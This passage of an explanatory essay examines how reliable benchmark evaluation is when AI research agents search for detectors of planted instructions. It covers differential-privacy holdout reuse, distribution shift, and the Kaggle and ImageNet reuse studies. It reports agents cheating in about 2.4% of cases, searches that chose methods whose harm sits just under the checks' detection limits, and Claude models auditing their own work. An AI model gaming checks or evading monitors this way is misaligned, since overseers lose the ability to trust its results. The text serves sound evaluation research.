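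The guarantee rests on differential privacy, a limit on how much any single example can affect the output. If somebody replaced one example in the holdout, the probability of any given series of answers would change by at most a factor of e^ε, where

ε = 2B / (σn)

If the answers barely depend on any one example, a detector that the team chose using those answers can't be closely fitted to the chance features of that holdout. Its accuracy there should be close to its accuracy on new examples from the same source. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), a companion paper, stresses that this kind of protection has to last through a sequence of analyses in which each answer shapes the next question.

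With 50,000 examples and the settings above, ε is 0.1, so the probabilities change by at most about 11%. The benchmarks in the August study average about 200 examples, so the same settings would give an ε of 25. The probabilities could then change by a factor of up to e^25, which is no protection. The team could add much more noise, but the answers would soon be too noisy to rank methods.

### Why the guarantee stops at the edge of the family

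Thresholdout also assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the holdout. Suppose that the holdout contains planted instructions and the team wants to know how its detector will handle some other family. The difference between the holdout score and that unknown recall has two parts:

recall on the other family − recall on the holdout = (recall on the other family − recall on all planted instructions) + (recall on all planted instructions − recall on the holdout)

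The algorithm keeps the last bracket small no matter how the team used the earlier answers, but it doesn't limit the first bracket, which could be almost as large as 1. Like the earlier corrections for choosing the best of many detectors, it accounts for sampling noise but not for a detector happening to do well on one family.

Putting the development families in the training set and the sealed family in the holdout wouldn't help. Detectors usually do worse on an unfamiliar family, so the two scores would often differ by more than the threshold even without overfitting. Five questions with gaps that large would exhaust the budget, and the sealed family could no longer be used as a holdout.

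The guarantee could in principle cover new families if the holdout were a random sample of families, with each family counting as one example. But n would then be the number of families. With 30 families, a budget of one and a noise rate of 0.02, ε is about 3.3, so replacing one family could change the probability of an answer by a factor of 28.

### Kaggle and ImageNet

Older evidence suggests that people can reuse a test set many times without much harm. On Kaggle, which runs machine learning competitions, entrants see their scores on one part of the test data while they work, and the final ranking uses another part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two scores in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

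In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) asked the same question about ImageNet, whose test images researchers had been reusing for years. They collected new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. But networks that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, by an even wider margin. If years of reuse had mainly taught researchers to fit the old images, those networks should have lost some of their lead. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to the new images being slightly harder.

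These results are a good reason not to dismiss every score on a familiar benchmark. They are less reassuring about the agents, partly because of test size. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so at 75% accuracy the sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. With 200 examples it is about 3 points, so a search can gain far more from chance. Another difference is that most people in those competitions presumably weren't extracting labels one at a time.

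Neither study tested a new mechanism, since Kaggle's final scores usually use data from the same source as the visible ones, and the new ImageNet pictures were meant to resemble the old. An accidental change in the difficulty of the pictures still lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 points, much more than anyone could trace to years of reuse. For a team worried about unfamiliar attacks, a change in the data is probably a bigger danger than reusing the same test.

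### Errors that survive the checks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that optimisation can make research errors harder to find even when agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent's work contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, which leaves 5 obvious and 45 subtle. The work now has half as many errors, but 90% of them are subtle. If the agent learns from these reviews, it will mainly learn to avoid the obvious errors.

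Bowkis and colleagues limit the argument to tasks without clear criteria, where human judgement is systematically unreliable. Chen and colleagues cite this limit in their favour, because their study uses a benchmark to decide whether a method works. This partly answers the objection, since an agent can't raise a benchmark score through persuasion, and the methods also did well in audits that were not used in the search. But people still had to judge whether the benchmarks measure deception, and whether success on one withheld benchmark means that a method works more widely. The InjecAgent result shows how easily the second judgement could have gone wrong.

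The August study also shows signs of the same effect, with automatic checks in place of human reviewers. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but the instruction-following check used only 200 prompts, so it could not detect drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods made instruction-following worse, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. A search that rewards safety and rejects only detectable damage tends to pick methods whose damage is just too small to detect.

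In another run, twelve agents spent a week training a larger model, GLM-4-32B. To screen out methods that made it refuse harmless requests more often, the researchers rated refusals from 1 to 10 and rejected any method whose whole 95% interval lay above 1.024. The search went right up to this limit. The winning method's interval began at 1.024, and every method with a higher safety score failed the check. The harm was slight, since the winner averaged 1.047 and the untrained model 1.011.

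Bowkis and colleagues also warn against counting related pieces of evidence as if they were independent. In the August study, Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, looked for cheating, conducted the audits and judged them. If these models tend to miss the same errors, an error could pass every stage. The 2.4% cheating rate includes only the cases that a Claude model recognised. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, since the agents still tend to reveal such plans in their reasoning, but says this might not hold for future models. Having people read a sample of the audits, or using a judge from another developer, would give a more independent check.
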